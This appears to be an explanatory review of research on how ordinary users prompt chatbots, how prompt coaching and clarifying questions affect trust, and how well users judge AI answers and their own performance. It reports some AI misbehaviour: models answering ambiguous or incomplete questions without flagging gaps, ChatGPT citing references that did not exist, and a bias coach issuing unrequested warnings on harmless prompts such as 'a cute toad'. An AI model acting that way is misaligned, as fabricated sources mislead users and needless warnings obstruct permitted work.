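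The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own pain more carefully. OpenAI also told the newspaper that it had phased out the model used in the trial and that its newer models answer health questions much better.

### How people prompt

An early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023), similarly found that people without AI expertise often fail when they try to design prompts. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (Koyuturk, Theophilou et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that inexperienced users struggle to write prompts that are both clear and detailed enough.

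Koyuturk and colleagues then tested whether guidelines help. They recruited 107 adults who had used ChatGPT at most twice and asked them to make it act as a personal teacher on the dangers of social media. Each person had three conversations, read one of three sets of guidelines, and then had three more, for a total of 642 conversations. The researchers wrote one set of guidelines for this task, took another from a published catalogue, and had ChatGPT generate the third.

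Both the prompts and the conversations improved after participants read the guidelines. For example, people who read the task-specific guidelines included more goals and described the chatbot's role more often. All three sets of guidelines worked about equally well, including the one that ChatGPT wrote, although the smallest group had only 20 people. But every participant received guidelines, so practice alone could explain the improvement. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, and its average accuracy against human labels was 73%. A conversation counted as successful if it had at least three of four features, such as staying on topic, but nobody checked whether ChatGPT's statements were true. The improvement therefore doesn't show that its answers deserved more trust.

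Without instruction, most people ask plain questions. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) had 937 US adults question ChatGPT about topics such as immigration, vaccines and artificial sweeteners. They looked for eight strategies from OpenAI's advice on prompting, including giving context, asking for sources and assigning a persona. They report that 179 people, or 19.1% of all participants, tried at least one. That is 24% of the 747 people whose conversations were usable. The most common strategies were giving context (75 people) and asking for sources (54), while only five people assigned a persona.

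More educated and Democrat-leaning participants used more of these strategies. The study didn't measure accuracy, so their answers may not have been more accurate. A plain question about a vaccine's side effects may already be enough for the model to answer accurately, and adding a persona doesn't supply any more facts.

A more demanding prompt can lead to an answer that people like less. In the same study, ChatGPT tended to use more complex language when prompts asked for things like sources or step-by-step reasoning. People who received more complex answers rated them lower, but their views on the topic ended up closer to what the answers supported. The researchers didn't vary complexity at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the pattern. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat ratings of an answer as a measure of its influence.

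It is harder to establish whether prompting skill affects how much people gain from chatbots. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to study language models for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final test, and the other group scored 48%. These scores include only students who finished. Nine people dropped out of the ChatGPT group and 20 dropped out of the other.

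The benefit of ChatGPT depended on what Anand and Idan call students' AI interaction competence, the ability to write good prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine the results. The benefit didn't measurably depend on grades or prior knowledge. The competence finding is hard to interpret, partly because the paper lists the measure among students' self-assessments in one place but states in another that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. The measure also combines prompting skill with evaluation skill, so students who gained more may have asked better questions, caught more errors or both.

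A simple roadmap of the topics to study raised beginners' average score from 38% to 45%, although the difference was only weakly significant. The roadmap seemed to help students with low competence most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. This fits the medical trial. People with little knowledge of a subject may mainly need to know what to ask about.

A chatbot can help weak writers enough to narrow the gap between them and skilled writers, even if the skilled ones write better prompts. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which more educated participants outperformed less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.139 with it.

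### Recognising a weak prompt

*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who can't write a good prompt can still recognise a bad one. In the study, 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 each worked on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model at the time. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, either precise or vague. Pupils judged whether the prompt was good, then used it or wrote their own. They rated each answer from 1 to 3 and finally explained the science in their own words.

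The researchers classified each answer as high-level if it was clear and explained a mechanism or supported an inference, for example, and as low-level if it was vague, circular or just an isolated fact. The prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt | High-level answers |
|---|---|
| Precise suggestion | 84.4% |
| Pupil's own prompt | 38.9% |
| Vague suggestion | 31.1% |

The gap between the precise and vague suggestions is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers had checked beforehand that their precise prompts produced better answers. The pupils' own prompts are better evidence, and they produced only slightly better answers than the vague ones.

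Pupils could barely tell good suggested prompts from bad ones. Their average d′ was 0.19, not significantly above the chance level of 0. Each pupil judged only six prompts, so individual scores are very noisy, and the study can't rule out a small ability. Pupils' judgements also had little effect on which prompts they used. They used 85% of those they considered good and 76% of those they considered bad, perhaps because using a ready-made prompt was less work than writing a new one.

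Pupils were no better at judging the answers. They gave a 2 or 3 to 71.4% of the low-level answers and 75.9% of the high-level ones, and their average d′ was 0.07. These percentages may overstate how gullible they were, because a 2 meant that the answer was general or incomplete, which is a fair description of a vague answer. But only 14 of the 63 pupils tried to get a better answer by asking follow-up questions, 22 in all, and pupils explained the science correctly in about half of the problems.

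Pupils with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at judging both prompts and answers, and those who felt more confident about the subject were worse at judging answers. Confidence was self-reported and the sample was small, so this doesn't show that knowing the subject is unhelpful. The study also measured whether pupils noticed shallow explanations, which is a different skill from noticing false ones.

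### Why the fault stays hidden

If a prompt omits an important detail, the answer can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose the tenant's flat is in Glasgow, but the tenant leaves this out of the prompt and the model applies English law. The letter is as fluent and well organised as a correct one would be. The tenant doesn't know that Scotland has its own rules, so they see nothing wrong and trust the letter because it reads well.

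*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* contrasts this with ambiguity. Both meanings of an ambiguous request are in the text for someone to notice, but nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. The assumption that replaces the missing fact can also affect every later reply in the conversation, so a tenant who asks a follow-up question about the deadline may get another answer based on English law.

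Being unable to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones limits how well users can calibrate their trust. Suppose half of a user's prompts are complete and get right answers 90% of the time, while the other half lack something and get right answers 50% of the time. A user who can't tell them apart may learn from experience that about 70% of answers are right. Their trust is correct on average, but 20 points too low for answers to complete prompts and 20 points too high for the rest. After finding a mistake, they may also blame the chatbot in general and become more suspicious of good answers, when adding one detail would have solved the problem.

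Chatbots often don't warn users that a question is ambiguous, even when the model can detect the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave language models ambiguous questions. The models often identified the ambiguity correctly when explicitly asked about it, but when given only the question, they overwhelmingly answered it directly. Giving the models retrieved documents made clarifying questions even rarer, which is a concern for chatbots that search the web.

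Wen and colleagues found much the same with research agents. When a question lacked details, the agents most often answered without indicating the gap. When they did detect one, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, those answers lost more quality than the ones in which the agent detected no gap, possibly because the most obvious gaps are also the most serious. Still, users can check a stated assumption. If the letter came with a note that it assumed a flat in England, the tenant could correct it in a few words.

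### Are newer models less sensitive to prompts?

Newer models depend much less on how people phrase a complete question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on questions from the US law-school admission test with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a strict answer format. The strongest models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, got 97–99% right in all three conditions. For those two, the study ruled out differences of more than two percentage points between conditions. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly found that leading models gave fairly stable answers about medical images when the wording changed, while some weaker open models often changed theirs.

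*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that newer models no longer need carefully crafted examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested format and the available tools. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words.

Missing facts are a different problem, because a better model can't deduce which city the tenant lived in. Unlike law-school questions, patients' messages often leave out facts needed for an answer. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one type of information at a time from written medical cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and by 7.2 without symptoms. Leaving out symptoms probably does more harm for people at home, who often have nothing else to report.

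*SymptomAI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini included the right diagnosis among its top five for 91.5% of short cases written to test symptom checkers, but for only 72.6% of conversations with members of the public. The cases were different, so the drop doesn't directly measure the effect of what people left out. Brevity doesn't explain it, since the conversations averaged 748 words and the written cases 78.

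A model can make up for an incomplete prompt by asking for what is missing. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that could request further details of a case one at a time. Models that obtained more of the available information were generally more accurate (r = 0.69), although stronger models may be better at both asking and diagnosing. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 68.1% accurate overall.

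When a prompt is vague, asking the user for the missing details is a more promising remedy than silently rewriting the prompt, since the user knows those details. OpenAI told The New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than an earlier version. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained models to ask useful questions before generating an image, and the skill carried over from simulated users to real people. But in *LHAW* (2026), agents that could question a simulated user still did worse than agents given the full instructions. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones in 38%, and Gemini models asked too few in 31%.

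Some older findings about prompts are therefore more out of date than others. The estimate that half the gain came from better prompts applies to one upgrade of an image generator and may not hold for chatbots today. Advice on personas and special phrasing probably matters less than it did in 2023, at least for questions that are already complete. The Oxford trial's error rates are also out of date, but its participants had trouble knowing which symptoms to mention, and a new model won't solve that problem unless it asks the right questions.

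## What happens to trust when the interface helps people write prompts?

An interface can help users complete a prompt before the chatbot answers, either with a prompt coach that comments on the prompt and suggests changes, or with a clarifying question about a missing detail. Both leave the decision to the user, unlike the automatic rewriting in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, which often changed people's meaning. Both may also affect how much people trust the answer, whether or not it improves.

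### Coaching people to write image prompts

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Prompt Detailed Enough?*, added a prompt coach to an image-generating chatbot and compared people who had it with people who didn't. Coaching led the 132 participants to write more detailed prompts, even though over half had initially believed that their prompts were sufficient. It also increased cognitive elaboration, or effortful thinking about the task, and people who elaborated more reported better-calibrated trust. People without the coach said they strongly wanted help with their prompts, but coaching did not significantly improve people's experience of the tool, perhaps because it interrupted them.

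*Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested coaching with a narrower aim. AI systems often produce stereotyped images, and more inclusive prompts are one way to reduce this. The researchers randomly assigned 344 people from an online survey platform to coaching on inclusiveness, coaching on adding detail, or no coaching. Everyone made an image of any character they liked and then answered questions about the experience.

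Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes a user's prompt for beautiful girls in a forest. The tool displayed a warning that the prompt defined female beauty mainly by appearance and might objectify the characters, then suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest". That wording also drops the girls, so a user who wanted them in the picture would have to edit or ignore the suggestion.

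People who received inclusive coaching were more aware of bias in AI systems than people who received no coaching. They were also more confident of writing effective prompts than people who received either no coaching or coaching on detail. The interruption alone doesn't explain their greater confidence, because the coaching on detail interrupted people too. But people may feel more capable after receiving advice without being able to write better prompts on their own.

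Chen and colleagues report that coaching affects trust only indirectly. They propose that it interrupts people, a deliberate obstacle that designers call "friction", and so makes them think harder about the prompt. They propose that this thinking then raises both people's trust in the system and their self-reported trust calibration.

### What an indirect effect shows

An indirect effect is the part of a treatment's effect that seems to pass through something else, called a mediator. Here the treatment is coaching and the mediator is elaboration. In the simplest analysis:

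indirect effect = a × b

The first number, a, is how much coaching raises elaboration. The second, b, is how much more trust people report for each extra point of elaboration, among people who received the same coaching. If coaching raises elaboration by 0.5 points and each extra point goes with 0.4 more points of trust, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of trust.

Random assignment supports a causal reading of *a*, the link between the interface and how much people think about their prompts, but not of *b*, the link between that thinking and trust, because people weren't randomly assigned to think more or less. People who enjoy making images may think harder about their prompts and also trust the tool more, even if neither causes the other.

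In a made-up example, half of the participants are enthusiasts who would score 5 out of 7 on both elaboration and trust without coaching, and the other half would score 3 on both. Coaching raises everyone's elaboration by 0.5 and leaves their trust unchanged. Within both the coached and uncoached groups, people with one more point of elaboration also have one more point of trust, so b is 1. The analysis would give an indirect effect of 0.5 and a direct effect of −0.5, which cancel out. A researcher could then report that coaching increased trust through elaboration, even though it didn't change anyone's trust.

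The real study may not have this problem, but its design can't rule it out. Participants also answered the questions after making their image, so those who came to trust the tool may have remembered thinking harder than they did. Because the reported effect on trust is indirect, people who received coaching didn't necessarily trust the system more on average. Their frustration may have reduced trust by about as much as elaboration raised it.

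To test the mechanism, researchers would need to vary elaboration directly. They could give all participants the same coaching, ask half to write down reasons for their wording, and see whether that half trusted the tool more.

More thinking doesn't always raise trust. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several ways to support people who make high-stakes decisions with AI. Questions that the AI generated for users encouraged engagement but reduced trust, particularly when they drew attention to the AI's errors. Trust probably depends more on what people discover than on how hard they think. A coach gives advice before the picture exists, so people think mainly about their own wording. That may improve their prompting skill, but it gives them little practice in evaluating results.

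### Whether the extra trust was justified

Both coaching experiments used image generators, and a picture of an imaginary character contains no factual details, such as a legal deadline or drug dose, that could be wrong. Users can usually see when a picture doesn't match their request, but they are more likely to miss a stereotype, especially one they share.

Even if the results are accurate, they don't show that more trust was appropriate. A warning that a system tends to produce stereotypes is a reason to trust it less, unless better prompts solve the problem. According to Penn State, some participants complained that the tool pointed out possible bias in their prompts but still produced images with biased elements. Those participants would have been right to lose trust. To find out whether trust matched quality, researchers would have to compare each person's trust with the quality of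 the images they received, rather than rely on people's own reports of how well calibrated their trust was.

Cheng Chen, the first author, suggests that coaching could promote appropriate trust. It might, if people learn which prompts cause problems and look more carefully at the resulting images. But the same questionnaire results could come from people who felt that their effort on a prompt must have improved the images.

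Helping users judge the image is a more direct way to improve their evaluation skill. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested interface features meant to help people recognise stereotypes about disability in images, and found in a controlled experiment with 103 people that such features could work. But people did not always want to avoid stereotypes. Participants wanted the people in their images to "look" disabled, which sometimes led them to perpetuate a stereotype unintentionally. A coach that treats every stereotyped prompt as an oversight will therefore be wrong about some users.

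### Frustration and the cute toad

Both kinds of coaching frustrated people more than no coaching did. Some of the frustration probably came from the interruption itself, since advice on adding detail doesn't imply that the user is prejudiced. The inclusive coaching also caused resentment, because some users felt the system was giving them "a slap on the wrist". One participant asked for "a cute toad" and received a warning about bias and a suggestion for better wording.

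Chen proposes to make the coach more sensitive to context, so that its advice fits the prompt and harmless requests don't trigger warnings. S. Shyam Sundar, another of the researchers, suggests letting users switch coaching on and off. *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) similarly suggests that users could control how often a system asks them to reflect on their prompts, and in how much depth.

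Letting users turn coaching off would reduce annoyance, but those who need it most might do so. In the 2024 experiment, over half of the participants thought their prompts were already good enough. Better targeting avoids this problem if the system can recognise which prompts need improvement. If it often can't, users will learn to ignore its advice, much as operators in Parasuraman and Riley's account neglected useful automation after frequent false alarms. The problem is probably worse outside an experiment, because people aren't being paid to keep using a tool that annoys them.

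### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question takes less effort to answer than coaching does to follow, because the user can supply one detail without rewriting the prompt. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how such questions affect how people treat the answer that follows. The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave each of them three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Participants pressed a button to send a prewritten request that listed the requirements. The assistant answered half of them immediately, and first asked the other half two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers.

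The researchers assembled the answers from prewritten paragraphs. Each participant received three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited this preference but took two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the error by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen. They could then accept the whole answer or select paragraphs to change and write a follow-up request.

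| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Planted errors named in a request | 38% | 30% (not significant) |
| Confidence in using the answer, out of 100 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions read the result faster and accepted more of both the correct and the wrong answers. On these group averages, d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changed, from 0.56 without questions to 0.66 with them. But c, which is lower when people are more willing to accept an answer, fell from 0 to about −0.4, so the questions mainly increased that willingness.

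Some of this willingness was reasonable. Participants could ask for changes to a recommendation they disliked, even if it met every requirement. Such requests fell from 19% of answers to 11% when the assistant asked about preferences first, presumably because more answers already suited the user. Some people who accepted a wrong answer after these questions would otherwise have rejected it as a matter of taste, so their acceptance doesn't show that the questions made errors harder to notice. The share of errors that people named in their requests is a stricter test of that, and the difference between the groups on this measure could be due to chance.

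The evidence is stronger for the topics that the questions covered. People named 23% of the errors in paragraphs on those topics and 37% of the errors in paragraphs on other topics, which is almost the same as the 38% in the group that answered no questions. People seem to have checked less carefully on the topics the assistant had asked them about.

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. A completed exchange may make a topic feel settled, as it often does between people. Or users may skim a paragraph because it follows their stated preference and so looks suitable. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions always came with answers that reflected the user's choices.

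Interviews with writers make the first explanation plausible. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), an assistant acknowledged what the writer was working on before it made a suggestion. One participant compared this to being on the "same wavelength" and said it gave them confidence that the next suggestion would be relevant. However, a relevant suggestion can still be inaccurate.

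### Trust ratings and behaviour

The questions had no significant effect on any of the three items in a standard trust questionnaire. Yet 81% of the people who received them agreed at least somewhat that the questions had made them trust the final answer more. Both results could be true, because the questionnaire measured trust in the assistant in general, whereas people's confidence in using the particular answers rose by seven points. People can also easily agree that their trust has increased when they have no earlier rating to compare it with.

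The trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in what people accepted. Ratings can also change without a measurable change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for claims in a chatbot's answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly. A study this small could easily have missed a modest change in reliance.

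### Are the questions worth asking?

In *Is That Clear?*, people accepted 39% of wrong answers without clarifying questions and 52% with them. The study can't show whether the questions make answers more accurate, because the researchers gave both groups the same proportion of wrong answers. In ordinary use, a good question may prevent an error. If these acceptance rates held elsewhere, users would accept fewer wrong answers overall if the questions cut the number of wrong answers by more than a quarter. For example, if questions reduced the number of wrong answers from 40 in 100 to 20, people would accept about 10 of them instead of about 16.

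Asking the user for a missing fact, such as whether the tenant's flat is in England or Scotland, could well prevent that many errors. The questions in the experiment were about taste, though, and telling an assistant that the user wants to install a lock personally makes it no more likely to account for a delivery date. Questions about taste make an answer more suitable and persuasive, but probably not much more accurate.

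Only 17% of participants agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, and the average rating for usefulness was about 8 out of 10. Participants also spent 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each response, not counting the time they took to answer the questions. But these questions were unusually convenient. There were only two per task, with ready-made options, and the researchers had chosen them from a larger set by rating how much they mattered to the decision. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which clarifying questions increased trust but took more mental effort, and in which poor questions made searches less successful.

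A question also helps only if the user understands it. The writers studied in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* generally preferred questions to instructions because questions left them in control, but questions worked less well when the writers lacked the knowledge to interpret them. A tenant who has never heard of deposit protection schemes may not know whether one holds their money. The chatbot would do better to ask which city the flat is in and whether the landlord sent any paperwork about the deposit.

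The participants in *Is That Clear?* didn't have to use the locks or live in the apartments they chose, and their bonus didn't depend on finding errors. People spending their own money may check more carefully. To encourage checking, the paper suggests that an assistant could show which requirements it has verified, separately from the preferences it has taken into account. The paper also suggests that the assistant could run extra checks on the topics it asked about, where users are most likely to miss errors.

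### Coaching when answers can be wrong

None of these studies coached people to write prompts for factual questions and then recorded which wrong answers they accepted. An experiment could randomly assign people to write prompts with or without coaching, then show both groups the same answers, some with planted errors. If coaching improves judgement, the coached group will be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their d′ will be higher. If it only makes people more trusting, they will accept more answers, both right and wrong, as participants did after the clarifying questions.

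A third group could receive well-written prompts without coaching, to separate the effect of having a good prompt from the effect of working on it. Researchers would also need a version that sends each prompt to a real chatbot, so that coaching could improve the answers themselves. The number of wrong answers that people accepted would then reflect changes in both the quality of the answers and people's trust in them.

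The experiment would need errors that some participants can find. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, each of 21 people saw one answer that broke a requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. If hardly anyone can find the errors, the experiment can't show whether coaching makes people better or worse at finding them. Participants should therefore be able to look facts up, and the researchers should record how often they do.

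## Do skilled users judge chatbots more accurately?

Users differ in how often they use chatbots, how well they understand language models, how well they think they understand them, and how much they know about the subject they're asking about. A housing lawyer, for example, may know little about AI but a lot about deposits. These differences can affect trust in different ways. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be experienced or knowledgeable, so most of the evidence shows which skills are correlated with better judgement, not which ones cause it.

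### Experience, self-ratings and test scores

Frequent users tend to feel that they understand AI, but they may not know more about it than less frequent users. In *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, Das, Thompson and Bego (2026) surveyed 212 engineering students in their first week at the University of Louisville. Students rated their own AI skills, reported how much experience they had, and answered 11 multiple-choice questions, including one about how to treat information that a chatbot provides for an assignment.

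Students' self-ratings were almost unrelated to their test scores (r = 0.07). Those with more experience rated themselves higher than the others did (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but scored lower on the test (55% against 60%). The difference in test scores is only about half a question, so the experienced students knew slightly less at most. It's more surprising that they didn't know more than the others.

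The test was short and its questions didn't fit together well (Cronbach's alpha was 0.53), which could hide a real relationship. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together:

0.07 ÷ √(0.53 × 0.77) ≈ 0.11

Even with perfectly reliable measures, then, the link between what students knew and what they thought they knew would probably be weak. Das and colleagues also cite the test's developers, who found that its scores predicted students' performance on tasks with AI better than self-ratings did. A study that measures AI literacy by self-report may therefore mostly measure confidence.

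### Does knowledge lower trust?

In the Edinburgh survey by Bouyzourn and Birch, frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who reported understanding language models trusted it less. Both patterns remained when the researchers analysed frequency, understanding and familiarity together. Familiarity and field of study made no measurable difference. Computer science students' trust in ChatGPT averaged 3.29 out of 5, and other students' averaged 3.11 (p = .31). Computer science students trusted it more than others did only for proofreading and writing, which suggests that they distinguished between tasks.

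Interviews with four of the students suggest that checking a chatbot's answers can also make users more cautious. One of them, a postgraduate in biomedical AI who understood the technology, had started to trust ChatGPT for finding information. He changed his mind when he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist.

The survey relied on students' own judgements of their understanding. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found a similar pattern in cross-country data and six further studies. People with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI, although respondents in four surveys expected the opposite. The ARF's summary for the advertising industry, *Lower AI literacy predicts greater receptivity to AI, this study finds*, explains that literacy here means objective knowledge and receptivity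 means interest in having AI complete tasks.

But being receptive to AI is different from trusting it. Tully and colleagues report that the pattern isn't explained by how capable people think AI is. Instead, people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. The link depends on the task, and tasks that don't seem to require those qualities inspire less awe. Someone may enjoy having a chatbot write a wedding speech because it feels like magic, yet expect as many mistakes as an AI expert would.

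Nor does lower trust necessarily mean better judgement. To test that, researchers have to compare people's confidence with whether the answers were right.

### Overestimating one's own score

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of this question. Participants worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law-school admission test. Participants using AI had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one prompt per problem, then choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. At the end, everyone estimated how many problems they had solved.

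Prompting skill mattered little in these studies because participants could click a button to copy each problem and its answer options, then paste them into the chat. About three quarters of prompts largely copied the problem. The studies therefore mainly tested whether people could judge ChatGPT's answers and their own performance.

| | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
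| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 0.61 |

In Study 1, people who used ChatGPT scored about 3.5 points higher than 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems without AI in an earlier study. They still did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65. The researchers estimated that the ChatGPT users' bias towards overestimating themselves was about twice as large as the earlier group's.

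Study 2 had its own comparison group without AI, and participants could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. ChatGPT users scored 3.6 points higher than the group without AI and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so both groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. The title of Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, suggests that AI caused the overestimation, but the fairer comparison in Study 2 doesn't support this.

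ChatGPT didn't measurably change discrimination either, meaning how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUC was about 0.6 in every group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Study 2, people with ChatGPT had an average confidence of 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong.

Both studies also measured AI literacy among the ChatGPT users, with a 31-item questionnaire about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores more (r = 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2). They gave higher estimates but didn't score higher. Critical appraisal correlated more weakly with overestimation, and significantly only in Study 2. Practical use didn't correlate significantly with it in either study.

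A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and part of the correlation may not come from knowledge. People who rate themselves generously may do so for both their AI skills and their test performance. Participants also filled in the literacy questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have concluded that they understood it.

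The evidence on discrimination is weaker still. Technical understanding was not significantly related to AUC in Study 1 (r = −0.10) and was associated with a lower AUC in Study 2 (r = −0.21). People who reported more understanding were also more confident on average, and when nearly all confidence ratings are close to 100, they leave little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Still, neither study found that people who consider themselves technically knowledgeable judge answers better. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's news release that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well.

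This can be consistent with the Edinburgh survey, where students who reported understanding language models trusted ChatGPT less, because the surveys asked about different things. People may distrust a chatbot in general and still be sure they have caught its mistakes. Tankelevitch and colleagues, who compared chatbot users to managers, would treat these as separate judgements, one about the worker and one about the manager's own ability to supervise.

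### Is this the Dunning-Kruger effect?

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who perform badly on a task tend to greatly overestimate themselves, while the best performers slightly underestimate themselves. They argued that the skills needed to do well are also needed to recognise good work. People often claim that AI amplifies this Dunning-Kruger effect by letting beginners produce expert-looking work.

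Fernandes and colleagues found something different. They fitted a model in which each person has a skill level θ:

share of problems solved = Φ(θ)

share they think they solved = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The function Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a share between 0 and 1. The bias b raises everyone's estimate, and σ measures how little people know about their own skill. When σ is 1, people's estimates vary about as much as their skill. When σ is larger, estimates bunch in the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves much more than strong ones, who may underestimate themselves.

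For the earlier group without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With these values, someone who solved 5 of the 20 problems would typically estimate 8, and someone who solved 15 would estimate 14. For the ChatGPT users in Study 1, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, so people with the same two scores would estimate about 8 and 17, which means strong performers were overconfident too. Study 2 gave a similar result, with a σ of 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it.

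Whether the effect disappeared depends on the model. In both studies, the lowest-scoring quarter of ChatGPT users still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter did, by about 4.5 points compared with 1.7 in Study 1. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because people who score 16 out of 20 can't overestimate themselves by more than 4. ChatGPT also made people's scores similar, which leaves smaller differences in skill for their estimates to reflect. The researchers caution that AI may have made people equally skilled but no more aware of how well they did.

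Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, uses these results to argue against the popular claim that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. The paper reviews existing research and proposes a different account called metacognitive decoupling. Normally, a person's work is a fair guide to what they understand. AI weakens this connection, because someone can produce good work without understanding it. Koch describes decoupling with three conditions:

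- the quality of the work improves much more than the person's understanding
- people's opinion of themselves rises about as much as the quality of their work
- their calibration gets worse or fails to improve

The second condition fits Study 2 well, since scores and self-estimates rose by nearly the same amount. The third fits only in its weaker form, because calibration didn't improve but didn't get worse either. Koch therefore overstates the result in describing a widening gap between performance and self-assessment.

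Fernandes and colleagues didn't test understanding, so evidence for the first condition must come from elsewhere. Koch cites a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during the sessions than students without it, but 17% worse on a later test without AI. Students who judged their ability by those sessions would have badly overestimated what they could do without AI. A second tutor, designed to protect learning, largely avoided the loss on the later test.

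In Decoupling, Koch also predicts that people will judge themselves more accurately when they have independent evidence of their competence, such as subject expertise or outside feedback, and less accurately when they rely on how fluent the AI's answer is. No experiment has yet measured all of the variables together.

### Confidence when the chatbot is wrong

People can feel confident simply because they have an answer, even if they know nothing about the subject. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, and some could consult an AI. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, and questions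 that it almost always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with AI declined 6%. Across the conditions without bonuses, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

A confidence of 76 was reasonable if participants believed from experience that chatbots get about three quarters of such questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool wasn't reliable, but participants didn't know that. The leading models the researchers also tried, including GPT-5.5, were often right on every question except the hardest. The experiments show how badly trust can mislead people when a normally helpful kind of system fails.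 They can't show how well people tell right advice from wrong, because participants received almost no right advice.

The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. Some people using AI must have known the correct answer or been able to work it out, but they gave it up or never tried to recall it, so their subject knowledge didn't protect them from error.

In the third experiment, paying for accuracy helped a little. Some participants won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither won nor lost money for declining. The incentive made people with AI ask for advice slightly less often, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%, but they still declined only 2% of the questions. Their results imply an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

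The researchers didn't measure AI literacy or knowledge of films, so the experiments can't show who was most affected. But people who had just read a wrong answer felt surer than people who had to rely on what they knew, so confidence is a poor substitute for a measure of skill.

### Who follows wrong answers?

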